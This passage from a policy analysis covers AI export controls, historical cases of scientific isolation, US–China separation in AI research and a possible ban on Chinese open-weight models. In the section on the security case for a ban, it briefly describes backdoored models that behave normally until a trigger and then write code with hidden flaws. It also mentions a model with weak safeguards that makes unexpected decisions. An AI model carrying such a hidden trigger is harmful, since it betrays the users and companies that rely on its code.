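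The US government was trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners who could already read how it worked. Researchers had published the methods, and programmers shared working code on the internet. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and others scanned the pages abroad. Software companies also pressed for change, and the government had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000.

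*Sovereign by necessity?* identifies the same problem in open-weight models, since copying them costs almost nothing. The comparison works less well for closed models. An encryption method fits on a few pages and runs on any personal computer, while the weights of a leading closed model are secret, take up far more space and need expensive chips to run. A competent programmer in the 1990s could write an encryption program from a textbook, but nobody can write out Fable's weights from a paper about how it works.

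Open-weight models lie between these cases. Their weights are public, so controls on copying them face much the same difficulty as the encryption rules did. But running a large model still takes a rack of equipment, so chip controls can limit how many copies a user runs.

BIS tried a much narrower software control in January 2020. It required a licence to export certain programs for analysing satellite images to any country except Canada. A program fell under the rule only if it did all of these things:

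- It let a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, in the images.
- It adjusted the examples to a common scale, colour and orientation.
- It trained a neural network on them.
- It used the network to find more of the same objects by matching their orientation.

The rule was so specific that it left most AI software unaffected, and a company could work out whether its product was covered. That specificity also made the rule easy to avoid, since a program that skipped the adjustment step fell outside it. BIS put the software in 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use this category for AI models, with published technical limits, so that every developer would know which models concerned the government.

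A general-purpose model has no fixed list of functions. The same model can write a sales report or search for flaws in a browser, so BIS would have to define the control by what a model can do in tests. CAISI already runs such tests on leading models before release, but Hoefer complains that no public standard connects the results to consequences. Such a standard would also have to specify how to test the model. A control on weights should be based on what the model can do without its safeguards, because a thief can remove them, while a control on use should be based on what customers can get the model to do with the safeguards on.

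## What scientific isolation cost in the past

Controls on chips and models also affect how easily researchers in different countries can learn from one another. Isolation, the loss of contact with foreign research, goods or people, can slow a country's science. Researchers hear about foreign results late and may spend months on a problem that somebody abroad has already solved. They have fewer possible collaborators and cannot visit foreign laboratories to learn the practical details that papers leave out. They may lack instruments that are made only abroad. They also have fewer outside critics, so mistakes can last longer. Soviet biologists worked for years under Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity, although Stalin's support probably did more than isolation to protect it.

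These costs are hard to measure because countries usually become isolated through wars or dictatorships, which damage science anyway. The best studies compare researchers who suddenly lost a lot of foreign contact with similar researchers who lost little. Economists call the method difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among those who lost contact) − (change among those who did not)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shortage of money. It measures one group's loss relative to the other, so it cannot show how much the whole world lost.

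### The boycott after the First World War

The First World War cut scientists in Germany and its allied countries off from colleagues in Britain, France and later the United States. German scientists had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. After the war, Allied scientists kept them out of most international conferences, and the boycott officially ended only in 1926. Germany sent 174 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1908 and none in 1920 or 1924.

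*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses date stamps on journals in Harvard's library to measure how long they took to arrive. Before the First World War, one German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. The delay grew to about 500 days in 1917 and was still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took about 27 days even during the war.

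The share of scientists' citations going to recent work from the other side also fell by about 85%, relative to work from their own country. Citations to enemy papers from before the war did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the newer papers rather than refusing to cite an enemy.

To measure the effect of scientific isolation during and after the First World War, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on leading research from the enemy side with fields that had relied on leading research at home. American biochemists, for example, had learned much of their subject from Germany. Before the war, 32% of their citations to leading research were to work from the enemy side, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than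 they would have if their output had followed that of the biologists. For Italian physicists, who relied unusually heavily on enemy research, the estimated loss was 55%.

Scientists' output fell most when they lost access to the best research. Losing access to the most-cited 1% of papers reduced it at least twice as much as losing access to the most-cited 3%. In fields like American biochemistry, the estimated fall in a scientist's yearly chance of publishing work worthy of a Nobel nomination was as large as the chance had been before the war. That estimate is less secure than the one for ordinary papers because it depends on only 234 nominees. The affected scientists also introduced fewer new terms that inventors later used in patents.

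The war could have caused some of this directly, but the result holds when Iaria and colleagues account for each country's war deaths or exclude chemists, many of whom were developing poison gas. It also holds across fields within the United States, where there was no fighting. Output in the U.S. fields that had relied on enemy research had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

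Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries lost about half as much output as those who had relied on enemy research, but this evidence is weaker because the statistical tests do not clearly separate the two groups' losses. Productive scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as less productive ones, partly because they had published more to begin with.

### When communist countries opened up

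The collapse of communism allows a test of what happens when isolation ends. Abramitzky and Sin (2014), in *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, studied 800,000 translations. Translations from Western languages into those of communist countries rose fourfold after the collapse and soon approached the levels usual in the West, while translations between communist countries' languages fell by two-thirds. The rise was most complete in the applied and social sciences, and in Eastern Europe and the Baltic states rather than the rest of the Soviet Union. Publishers had evidently left out many books that readers wanted. But a translation shows only that an idea has become available, and Abramitzky and Sin did not measure whether scientists then discovered more.

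Ending scientific isolation can also hurt people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary (2012). In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians by how much their research overlapped with Soviet specialities. Those with the most overlap became less productive. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper.

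Borjas and Doran found that the total output of established American mathematicians shrank and that the newcomers' work filled the gap. The newcomers did not appear to greatly increase the total amount of mathematics, probably because universities and journals did not add many jobs and pages for them. The finding is therefore mainly about competition for jobs. American mathematicians might still have gained if they had received the same Soviet ideas through letters and journals, without competing with the people who had them.

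### Losing Google in China

Researchers can lose touch with foreign work even when they are free to read it. Google stopped running its censored Chinese search page in 2010, and its search engine then became very difficult to reach from mainland China. In June 2014 the Chinese government blocked all of Google's services, but scientific websites and databases stayed available.

Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, studied China's 2014 block on Google. They matched American patents by inventors in China with similar ones by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, who could still use Google. After the block, the economic value of the Chinese inventions fell by about 8%, or $57,000 each, relative to the others. Inventors in China also drew less on ideas from outside their usual fields. Those with many collaborators were less affected, presumably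 because they could ask a colleague.

Hussinger and Palladini examined Google's earlier exit in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (2024) and found much larger losses. They studied economists because economists need little equipment and publish mostly in journals, and compared those in mainland China with those in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

| Economists in mainland China | Change in publications | Change in citations |
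|---|---|---|
| All | −28% | −30% |
| With foreign co-authors | −20% | −22% |
| Top quarter by earlier citations | −39.5% | −37.5% |
| Lowest group by earlier citations | −20% | No significant change |

Economists with foreign co-authors lost less output, which suggests that reduced access to information was part of the problem, since a co-author abroad can pass on new papers. But even their output fell by a fifth. Mainland universities also had their own rules on funding and promotion, and changes in those rules could explain some of the gap with Taiwan and Hong Kong. The direction of the effect is therefore probably more reliable than the 28% figure.

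The two studies also use different starting dates. If inventors had already lost most of their use of Google in 2010, the 8% fall after 2014 understates the full loss. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* finds that the 2010 exit also led to a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of innovation at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge.

### Soviet computers under embargo

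The history of Soviet computing is closer to the dispute over AI chips, but it has no comparison group. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from communist countries. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, reports that CoCom's 17 members had no binding treaty and that only the United States controlled what buyers did with goods after the first sale. The early control lists even included typewriters. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, European companies wanted to sell computers in the East by the 1970s, and the United States kept Britain in the system by letting it export slower machines while strictly controlling faster ones.

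Soviet engineers began well. In 1951, two years after a British machine, their MESM became the first computer in continental Europe to store its own program. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, calls the MESM close to the technical state of the art, although Soviet engineers learned about Western work mostly from publications.

The gap widened when Western businesses began buying computers to keep records. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistorised successor in about 15 years. Poor hardware held back software. A compiler, which translates a readable programming language into machine instructions, could fill most of a Soviet computer's memory, so programmers wrote mostly in machine instructions until the early 1970s. Factories offered little support, and computer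 centres modified their own machines, so even two centres with the same model often could not share programs. Goodman found that many trained specialists were duplicating work already done abroad and in the Soviet Union.

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary project, gives the reasons in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. Nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously attempting to write comparable system software, and copying IBM's design would let Soviet users run IBM's software. IBM's documentation was also the most complete, and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of its manuals. The government considered buying licences from ICL in Britain and Siemens in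 Germany but did not provide the foreign currency in time. The American embargo kept IBM out of the Soviet market.

Levin dates the final decision to the end of 1969. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet official had leaked it about five years earlier. Officials may have favoured IBM's design long before they stopped considering other designs.

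Engineers in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe reproduced how IBM's System/360 computers worked without copying every part. They could then use software that IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of person-years writing. Goodman thought the West had no effective way to withhold this software, since thousands of IBM customers had copies. But the project took as long as IBM's original one. The Soviet bloc showed six models in Moscow in 1973, about eight years after IBM began selling the System/360. Its engineers then started copying IBM's next family of computers, so they were always waiting to see what the West would build.

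The embargo prevented the Soviet Union from buying the best machines and the training and repairs that came with them. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, argues that controls like these were critical to the West's success. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that Western controls and Soviet policy together sustained and widened the gap between the two sides.

Soviet planning and policy also held back the country's computing. Planners judged computer factories mainly by how many processors they made, so managers had little reason to supply good printers or help customers. The government restricted its own scientists' travel. Goodman believes the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them. Agencies also competed for the few foreign machines that arrived. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the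 state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study from the research organisation RAND, finds that the Soviet Union learned well from foreign technology in priority military fields but poorly in the weaker sectors that imported most of it.

Comparing the Soviet Union with Eastern Europe gives a rough way to separate the effects of isolation from those of planning. East Germany and Hungary also had planned economies and were under CoCom's controls, but their specialists had more contact with the West. Goodman judged that some of these countries were ahead of the Soviet Union for their size, and thought this contact was probably one of the most important reasons. East Germany had also inherited a strong precision-engineering industry, so the comparison is far from perfect. Still, it suggests that isolation did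 harm beyond that of planning, and that the Soviet government imposed much of that isolation on itself.

### How China built nuclear weapons

China developed nuclear weapons under a stricter embargo. During the Korean War, the United States and its allies restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s but broke a promise to supply a sample bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, launched a nuclear warhead on a missile two years later, and tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

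Earlier contact with other countries had given China's nuclear and missile programmes a start. Soviet experts had helped to plan a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, and Chinese engineers had learned to build missiles by copying a Soviet one. Several leading scientists had trained in the West. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, had been a professor at the California Institute of Technology, and the bomb designer Deng Jiaxian had a doctorate from Purdue University. By the time China was cut off, it had acquired much of the knowledge that is hardest to learn from papers.

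Building a bomb also suited an isolated country better than computing did. Chinese scientists knew that a bomb was possible because other countries had built one, and the design that worked in 1945 still worked in 1964. A few weapons were useful at almost any price, whereas a computer industry needs thousands of cheap, reliable machines and has competitors that improve theirs every year. Central planning was less of a handicap for a project with one customer and first claim on people and materials. The rest of a very poor country had to do without those people and materials, and it went through a severe famine while the programme was under way.

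### What carries over to AI

Slow journals are the least relevant part of this history. AI researchers post preprints, papers that have not yet gone through a journal's review, and colleagues abroad can read them within hours. The wartime delay would be very expensive in AI. If methods improve threefold a year, a laboratory working with methods 500 days old would need

3^(500 ÷ 365) ≈ 4.5 times as much compute

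A one-day delay would add about 0.3%. Blocking access to public papers would therefore seriously harm a country's researchers, but chip controls alone do not block that access.

The finding about the top 1% of research is harder to apply to AI because leading AI companies publish little about their best methods. Neither foreign researchers nor most university researchers in the same country can read about those methods, even when borders are open. This knowledge spreads mainly when people change jobs or talk to one another. Limits on visas, hiring and collaboration may therefore cut off more of the most valuable knowledge than limits on papers would.

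The Soviet experience with software more closely resembles the shortage of chips. Programmers with small machines could not practise the methods that large machines made possible. AI researchers with few chips are better off because they can still invent many methods in small experiments, though they may be unable to test which ones work in a very large training run. The mathematicians' case is also relevant when compute is scarce. If a country admits more AI researchers without adding chips, some will compete for the same machines, and total output may grow less than the number of researchers.

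China now has fewer of the domestic weaknesses that made the embargo on the Soviet Union so effective. Galeev and Sastry point out that China sells technology abroad and has recruited specialists from companies such as ASML and TSMC, while the Soviet Union could do neither on any significant scale. But they think Chinese companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips in a way that resembles Soviet waste.

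The best precedent depends on what a government is trying to prevent. Developing a particular dangerous AI ability resembles building the atomic bomb, because the goal is fixed and a few copies are enough, so a determined country will probably succeed. Keeping up with the best AI across a whole economy is more like keeping up with IBM. Isolation can do more damage in that case, especially if the country also manages its own resources badly.

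## What separation from foreign AI research costs today

The United States and China began to separate their research in the late 2010s, without a war or a full embargo. Researchers in each country can still read the other's papers and download its open-weight models, but joint work has become riskier and harder to fund. Economists have studied the effects with the same difference-in-differences method that Iaria and colleagues used for the First World War. Most of these studies cover medicine or science as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

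### American scientists with Chinese partners

In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, wrote to American universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign money. By July 2021 the known cases involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China. The Justice Department ran its China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to catch economic espionage, but also used it to pursue researchers for undisclosed ties to China.

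The investigations affected far more people than those investigated. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign partners were all elsewhere. From 2019, the first group published 2.1% fewer medical papers a year than if it had followed the second group's trend. Citations to all its work fell by 10.5%.

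Some of the drop in citations may reflect a smaller readership rather than weaker research, since a paper with a Chinese co-author probably reaches more Chinese scientists. But the result also held when Jia and colleagues accounted for journal rankings. The pandemic is another possible cause, but the decline started in 2019 and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese partners. Twelve scientists told the researchers about lost funding, fewer students from China and a reluctance to start new projects there. *Pandora's Box* reports that the NIH's director later acknowledged government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

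Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, tracked federal funding across science and engineering, including computing. They matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with colleagues in other countries. After 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year, relative to the second. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second. Engineering and computing were among the fields that lost the most people.

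Many scientists changed their research topics, which on average protected some of their funding. Changing topics did not help scientists in the most sensitive fields, which include digital hardware, and it gave little protection to those of Asian descent or early in their careers. The missing grants presumably went to other scientists, so the loss to this group overstates the loss to American research. The country still loses something when an expert gives up a speciality, and Li and colleagues found that papers on the new topics drew fewer citations.

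### How far AI research has separated

US–China research collaboration in critical technologies peaked in 2019, although the United States is still China's largest research partner, according to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. In machine learning, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the share of international papers between 2020 and 2024 to less US–China collaboration. WIRED found that about 3% of more than 5,000 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, as reported in The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026).

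A fall in the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors does not prove that politics drove researchers apart, because the share also falls when purely domestic research grows faster than joint work. Suppose Chinese scientists write 400 papers a year, 100 of them with foreigners, and later write 550, 110 of them with foreigners. Joint work has grown, but the international share has dropped from 25% to 20%. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) supports this explanation with the finding that China's international share fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022, with drops ranging from 2.7 percentage points in engineering to 17.3 in psychology. US security policy is unlikely to have targeted psychology, the field with the largest drop.

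*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share of European co-authors on Chinese papers kept rising after 2018, while the share of American co-authors began to fall sharply. Growth in Chinese research alone should have reduced the share of every foreign partner. It therefore explains part of the general trend, but American policy probably explains much of the break with the United States.

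*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) traces AI research ties from 2000 to 2021 and finds that Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Italy and Spain moved closer to both the United States and China, while Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. A method that an American group shares in Tokyo or Toronto can therefore still reach Beijing through people who work with both sides.

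The loss to AI research when joint work stops is harder to measure. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* covers more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers. As the title indicates, joint papers have more impact, but well-known researchers find foreign partners more easily and might have written influential papers anyway. The estimates from Jia and colleagues are better evidence of a loss because they compare the same people before and after.

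### People from abroad in American AI

American AI depends heavily on immigrants. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They also put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories at "up to 70 percent", which is a maximum rather than an average. People born abroad may since have become citizens, so neither figure measures how many people a rule on foreign nationals would affect.

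The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year, according to *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The full report, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), instead gives net flow (arrivals minus departures), which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals stay the same. If 1,000 people arrive each month and the number leaving rises from 675 to 974, the net flow drops from 325 to 26. From the data, we can tell that the United States is gaining far fewer AI researchers than it did, but not whether fewer are arriving or more are leaving.

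The figures are twelve-month rolling averages and appear to count people per month. If so, the yearly gain fell from about 3,900 people to about 300. The country had about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in 2025, so the peak gain increased that group by nearly 2% a year and the latest increases it by about 0.1%. A slowdown like this would take years to shrink the workforce noticeably, though it could do harm sooner if the missing people were unusually good. The data cover only talent outside China, so they may miss much of the movement between China and the United States.

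*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) studied Chinese students using online CVs, with ethnicity inferred from names. (The lead author is the economist Robert Flynn, not the Carrick Flynn who ranked export controls.) After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8% to 11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing.

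Formal rules do not explain all of this. The changes began around 2016, before the investigations, and affected people with no professional ties to China. Applications and enrolments fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states, and earlier research had found no rise in student visa refusals. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were reacting to perceived hostility. Even a carefully drafted rule may therefore have broad effects, and repealing it may not bring people back quickly. The data on new doctoral students end in 2019, too early to measure the effect of the chip controls.

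### University groups under tighter rules

A university group working with published methods and open-weight models seldom needs an export licence, because the rules exempt published information and most fundamental research. The exemption would protect the group much less if BIS controlled a model's weights or use. The group could still publish its results, but showing the controlled technology to a foreign student could count as a deemed export.

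Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) warns that broad controls of this kind would force universities to cut back their AI research dramatically. It cites a 2021 report in which foreign nationals made up 72% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences. If five such students joined a group at random, the chance that none of them would be foreign is

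0.28^5 ≈ 0.2%

The group would have to check whether each foreign student needs a licence, and keep those who need one but don't have it away from the controlled files, shared computers and some of its meetings. A company can hire staff for this, but Brookings considers separate research spaces impractical for most universities. Officials may also write a rule without leaving time for such arrangements, as they did in the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which covered the company's own foreign employees.

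A developer that checks and approves organisations one at a time will probably begin with large companies, as OpenAI did when it released a model to about 20 partners. An approved university might be held responsible for how thousands of students use the model. Developers also filter requests that seem related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that these filters can block legitimate researchers in related fields, and that only large corporations have access to unfiltered models.

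Visa limits can affect where students choose to study. In 2018 the State Department limited the length of visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields. A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who has to renew a visa during that time risks getting stuck abroad after a conference or a visit home. That risk gives applicants a reason to choose Canada or Britain even if the United States would have admitted them.

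### American work on Chinese papers and models

A complete separation would also cut American researchers off from Chinese results. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had an author in the United States and 41 had one in China, according to Stanford HAI. In 2021 the counts were 64 and 33. The figures may overstate China's share, because a paper with authors in both countries counts for both and Chinese scientists tend to cite one another. But Chinese work still makes up a large part of the leading research, and historically, losing access to leading research did the most damage.

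American scientists do not seem to make full use of this work. Across the sciences, Chinese researchers cite American papers far more than the reverse, and American researchers show almost no tendency to cite Chinese ones, according to *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026). But citations miss some kinds of use, such as when an engineer downloads a Chinese model and benefits from the research behind it without citing a paper.

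Researchers use open-weight models heavily because they can inspect and change them, and keep a downloaded copy that still works. They can't do this with closed models, so they may be unable to repeat an experiment after the developer retires the model. Dong and colleagues examined 74,029 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2026. About a third of the papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had used at least one that was no longer available by June 2026.

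Chinese companies publish many of these models. Of the 22,883 papers in the same collection that used open-weight language models, 8,788 used Alibaba's Qwen and 3,815 used DeepSeek. Meta's Llama was still ahead, with 15,126. Authors in the United States used open-weight models in about 56% of their papers. If they chose Qwen as often as authors elsewhere, the share of American papers using it would be

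0.56 × (8,788 ÷ 22,883) ≈ 21%

The true share is probably lower, since Chinese authors are likely to favour Qwen. WIRED's analysis of NeurIPS found Qwen in just over 60 papers by American authors, about 1% of all the papers it examined. The two results differ partly because NeurIPS covers much more than language and WIRED's total includes papers from every country. Qwen is common in American language research, but neither source gives an exact figure.

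Evidence about companies is weaker. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that most American AI start-ups "seem to be" using Chinese weights somewhere in their products. As an investor, Sequoia probably sees many start-ups, but this is an impression rather than a count. OpenRouter is a service that sends developers' requests to many models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of business use.

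Price is a large part of the appeal. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

Chinese open-weight models also lead American ones in downloads, with 1.15 billion to 723 million by March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Downloads are a poor count of users, because automated tests download small models repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. The models that developers build on are a better sign of dependence, and in February 2026, 69% of new adaptations of open-weight models started from Qwen.

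### What a ban would remove

Most bans so far have been narrow. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. The app sends users' questions to servers in China, but a copy of the weights on an American computer does not. Senator Hawley's much broader bill would probably have made it illegal to download Chinese weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that policymakers have continued to consider restrictions while American use of Chinese models grows.

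The first difficulty in writing a ban is deciding which models count as Chinese. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Qwen alone has more than 100,000 adaptations on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A ban on only the original weights would let an American company train Qwen a little further and release it under a new name, while a ban on every descendant would remove many models that Americans have made. According to Sequoia Capital, Western laboratories also use the outputs of Chinese models to train their own, so the strictest ban could cover even models with no Chinese weights.

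Researchers could switch to American open-weight models for much of their work. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the adoption expected for models of their size. But according to Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in December 2026, so a ban would have set back researchers who need the best open weights by about three months.

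For an ordinary research group, much of the cost is the time it takes to redo work. Suppose a group is halfway through a project that adapts a Chinese model and has to switch to an American one of the same size:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 8 billion weights, the median in the papers Dong and colleagues studied |
| Text used in each training run | 1 billion tokens |
| Computation | 6 operations for each weight and token, a standard approximation |
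| Chips | H100s at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, rented at $2 an hour |
| Runs to repeat | 20 |
| Staff time | Two doctoral students for three weeks each |
| Cost of a student | $1,500 a week, including stipend, tuition and benefits |

Each run takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.8 × 10^19 operations, or

4.8 × 10^19 ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 121,000 seconds, or about 34 chip-hours

The total cost is then

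20 × 34 × $2 + 2 × 3 × $1,500 ≈ $10,400

Almost 90% of the total pays for the students' time. Using a model with 70 billion weights would raise the computing cost from about $1,400 to $11,800 and the total to about $20,800. The staff costs and the number of runs are guesses, and the total changes in proportion to them.

The estimate also assumes that the American model works equally well. Some projects would fail after the switch because their method relies on something particular to Qwen. If one project in 20 had to start again and spend about $78,000 on another year of a student's work, the average cost per project would rise by $3,900. A group that studies Chinese models, for example to find out which questions they refuse to answer, could not switch.

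These sums are small for one well-funded group, but a ban would affect many groups at once and hurt those with little money the most. They could pay for a closed model instead, but then they could not examine or change its weights.

### The security case for a ban

A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or situation appears, and then to do something harmful, such as writing code with a hidden flaw. Users who have the weights can test for this, but nobody can yet interpret a large model's weights reliably enough to rule it out. The danger is greatest where a model writes software or acts on its own inside a company's network, and smallest where researchers run it on a computer with no internet connection.

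Weak safeguards, such as those of Moonshot's Kimi K3, are a separate concern. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Moonshot warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. A ban would keep American businesses from using K3 carelessly, but it would not stop foreign attackers from using it against those businesses.

Luong argues that Chinese developers attract more users by publishing their models and charging little, and that this wider use helps them improve the next version. American start-ups that build on Qwen contribute to this. Some may also be relying on access that Chinese companies or the Chinese government could cut off, although the start-ups would keep any versions they had already downloaded.

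These arguments support limits on Chinese models in government systems, power grids and other places where a hidden flaw could do serious damage. They are much weaker for limiting research, because American scientists need the weights to look for hidden behaviour. A ban without a research exception would leave Americans knowing less about models that the rest of the world still uses.

### What China has lost

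American restrictions have also hurt Chinese science. Aghion and colleagues compared researchers in China who had worked intensively with Americans but not Europeans to those who had worked intensively with Europeans but not Americans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6% relative to the second's, and the number of papers it published in the top 5% of journals fell by about 9%. The losses were greatest for the most successful researchers, those in fields where Americans lead, and those whose American partners had played a leading role.

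Chinese researchers could not easily replace these partners. If they could, losing the one American on a four-author paper would reduce their output by about a quarter of a paper. The researchers in the study lost about four times as many top papers as this calculation predicts, as if each paper had depended on its American author. Extending this result to the whole country, Aghion and colleagues estimate that China published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of the 72,000 it would have published otherwise, and 4% fewer papers overall.

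They call the overall effect modest because China's output kept growing quickly. A loss of one top paper in six seems more than modest, but the figure comes from a rough calculation, and a similar study they cite found a considerably smaller effect.

By contrast, Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016, scientists in China cited American research less, especially recent and leading work, yet those who had relied on it published about as much as before. This and the earlier result can both be true, because Chinese researchers lost partners but could still read the papers. China's own policy may also explain part of the fall in citations, since in 2020 its government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals.

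Chinese AI researchers have kept using American closed models despite the developers' regional blocks. According to Dong and colleagues, about 55% of language-processing papers from China used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, almost the same share as for American papers. Some researchers presumably got access through foreign colleagues, and others through resellers. The figure counts a few questions to a model the same as months of use, so it shows that researchers have access, but not how good or dependable that access is.

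Public data on the chips in Chinese universities are scarce. The typical open-weight model in these papers has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and fit on a good gaming card. A Chinese university can run such a model despite the chip controls, and renting a few dozen H100s abroad is far below the threshold of the November 2026 rule. Chip shortages matter much more for experiments on very large models, and American universities often cannot afford those experiments either.

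Both Chinese and foreign governments have made it harder for Chinese AI researchers to meet foreign colleagues. Some could not get visas for NeurIPS 2024 in Canada, according to Jiang in *NeurIPS, the 'AI Olympics', gets new hurdles in Canada*, although Chinese participation rose that year. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. Researchers who stay at home can watch the talks online but miss private conversations about what failed and where people might work next.

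China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 included a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, but the two plans since then have not. The Quincy Institute cautions that this does not mean cooperation has become unimportant to the government.

China has gained some people from the separation. Jia and colleagues found signs that American scientists with Chinese partners became more likely to leave the United States after 2018, although not all of them will have gone to China. The Chinese government has long recruited scientists abroad through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program, and a hostile climate in America makes its offers more attractive. An earlier example is Qian Xuesen, who moved to China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile programme, after the US government had revoked his security clearance and kept him under partial house arrest for about five years.

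### Russia since 2022

Russia lost its foreign contacts much faster. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, researchers almost everywhere stopped working with Russian scholars, in fields from the humanities to Arctic climate science, according to The Conversation's *It's getting harder for scientists to collaborate across borders*. The United States and its allies also cut Russia off from most advanced chips, and TSMC stopped making the Baikal and Elbrus processors that Russian companies had designed.

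In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 information technology specialists, around a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left the country that year and were living abroad. The figure covers all kinds of programmers, so the number of AI researchers among them is unknown. In 2024 the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, sold the Russian business and became Nebius, which rents out AI chips from data centres in the West.

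None of this measures how much AI research Russia has lost. Stanford's figures on the movement of AI researchers leave Russia out, and a count of Russian papers would be hard to interpret, because papers by researchers who have left count for other countries and some Russian work now appears only in Russian journals. A fall in output would also be hard to attribute to isolation alone, because Russia lost partners, chips and people within months while it was fighting a war. China's experience is a better guide to what restrictions on research do by themselves.

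### What openness gives to a rival

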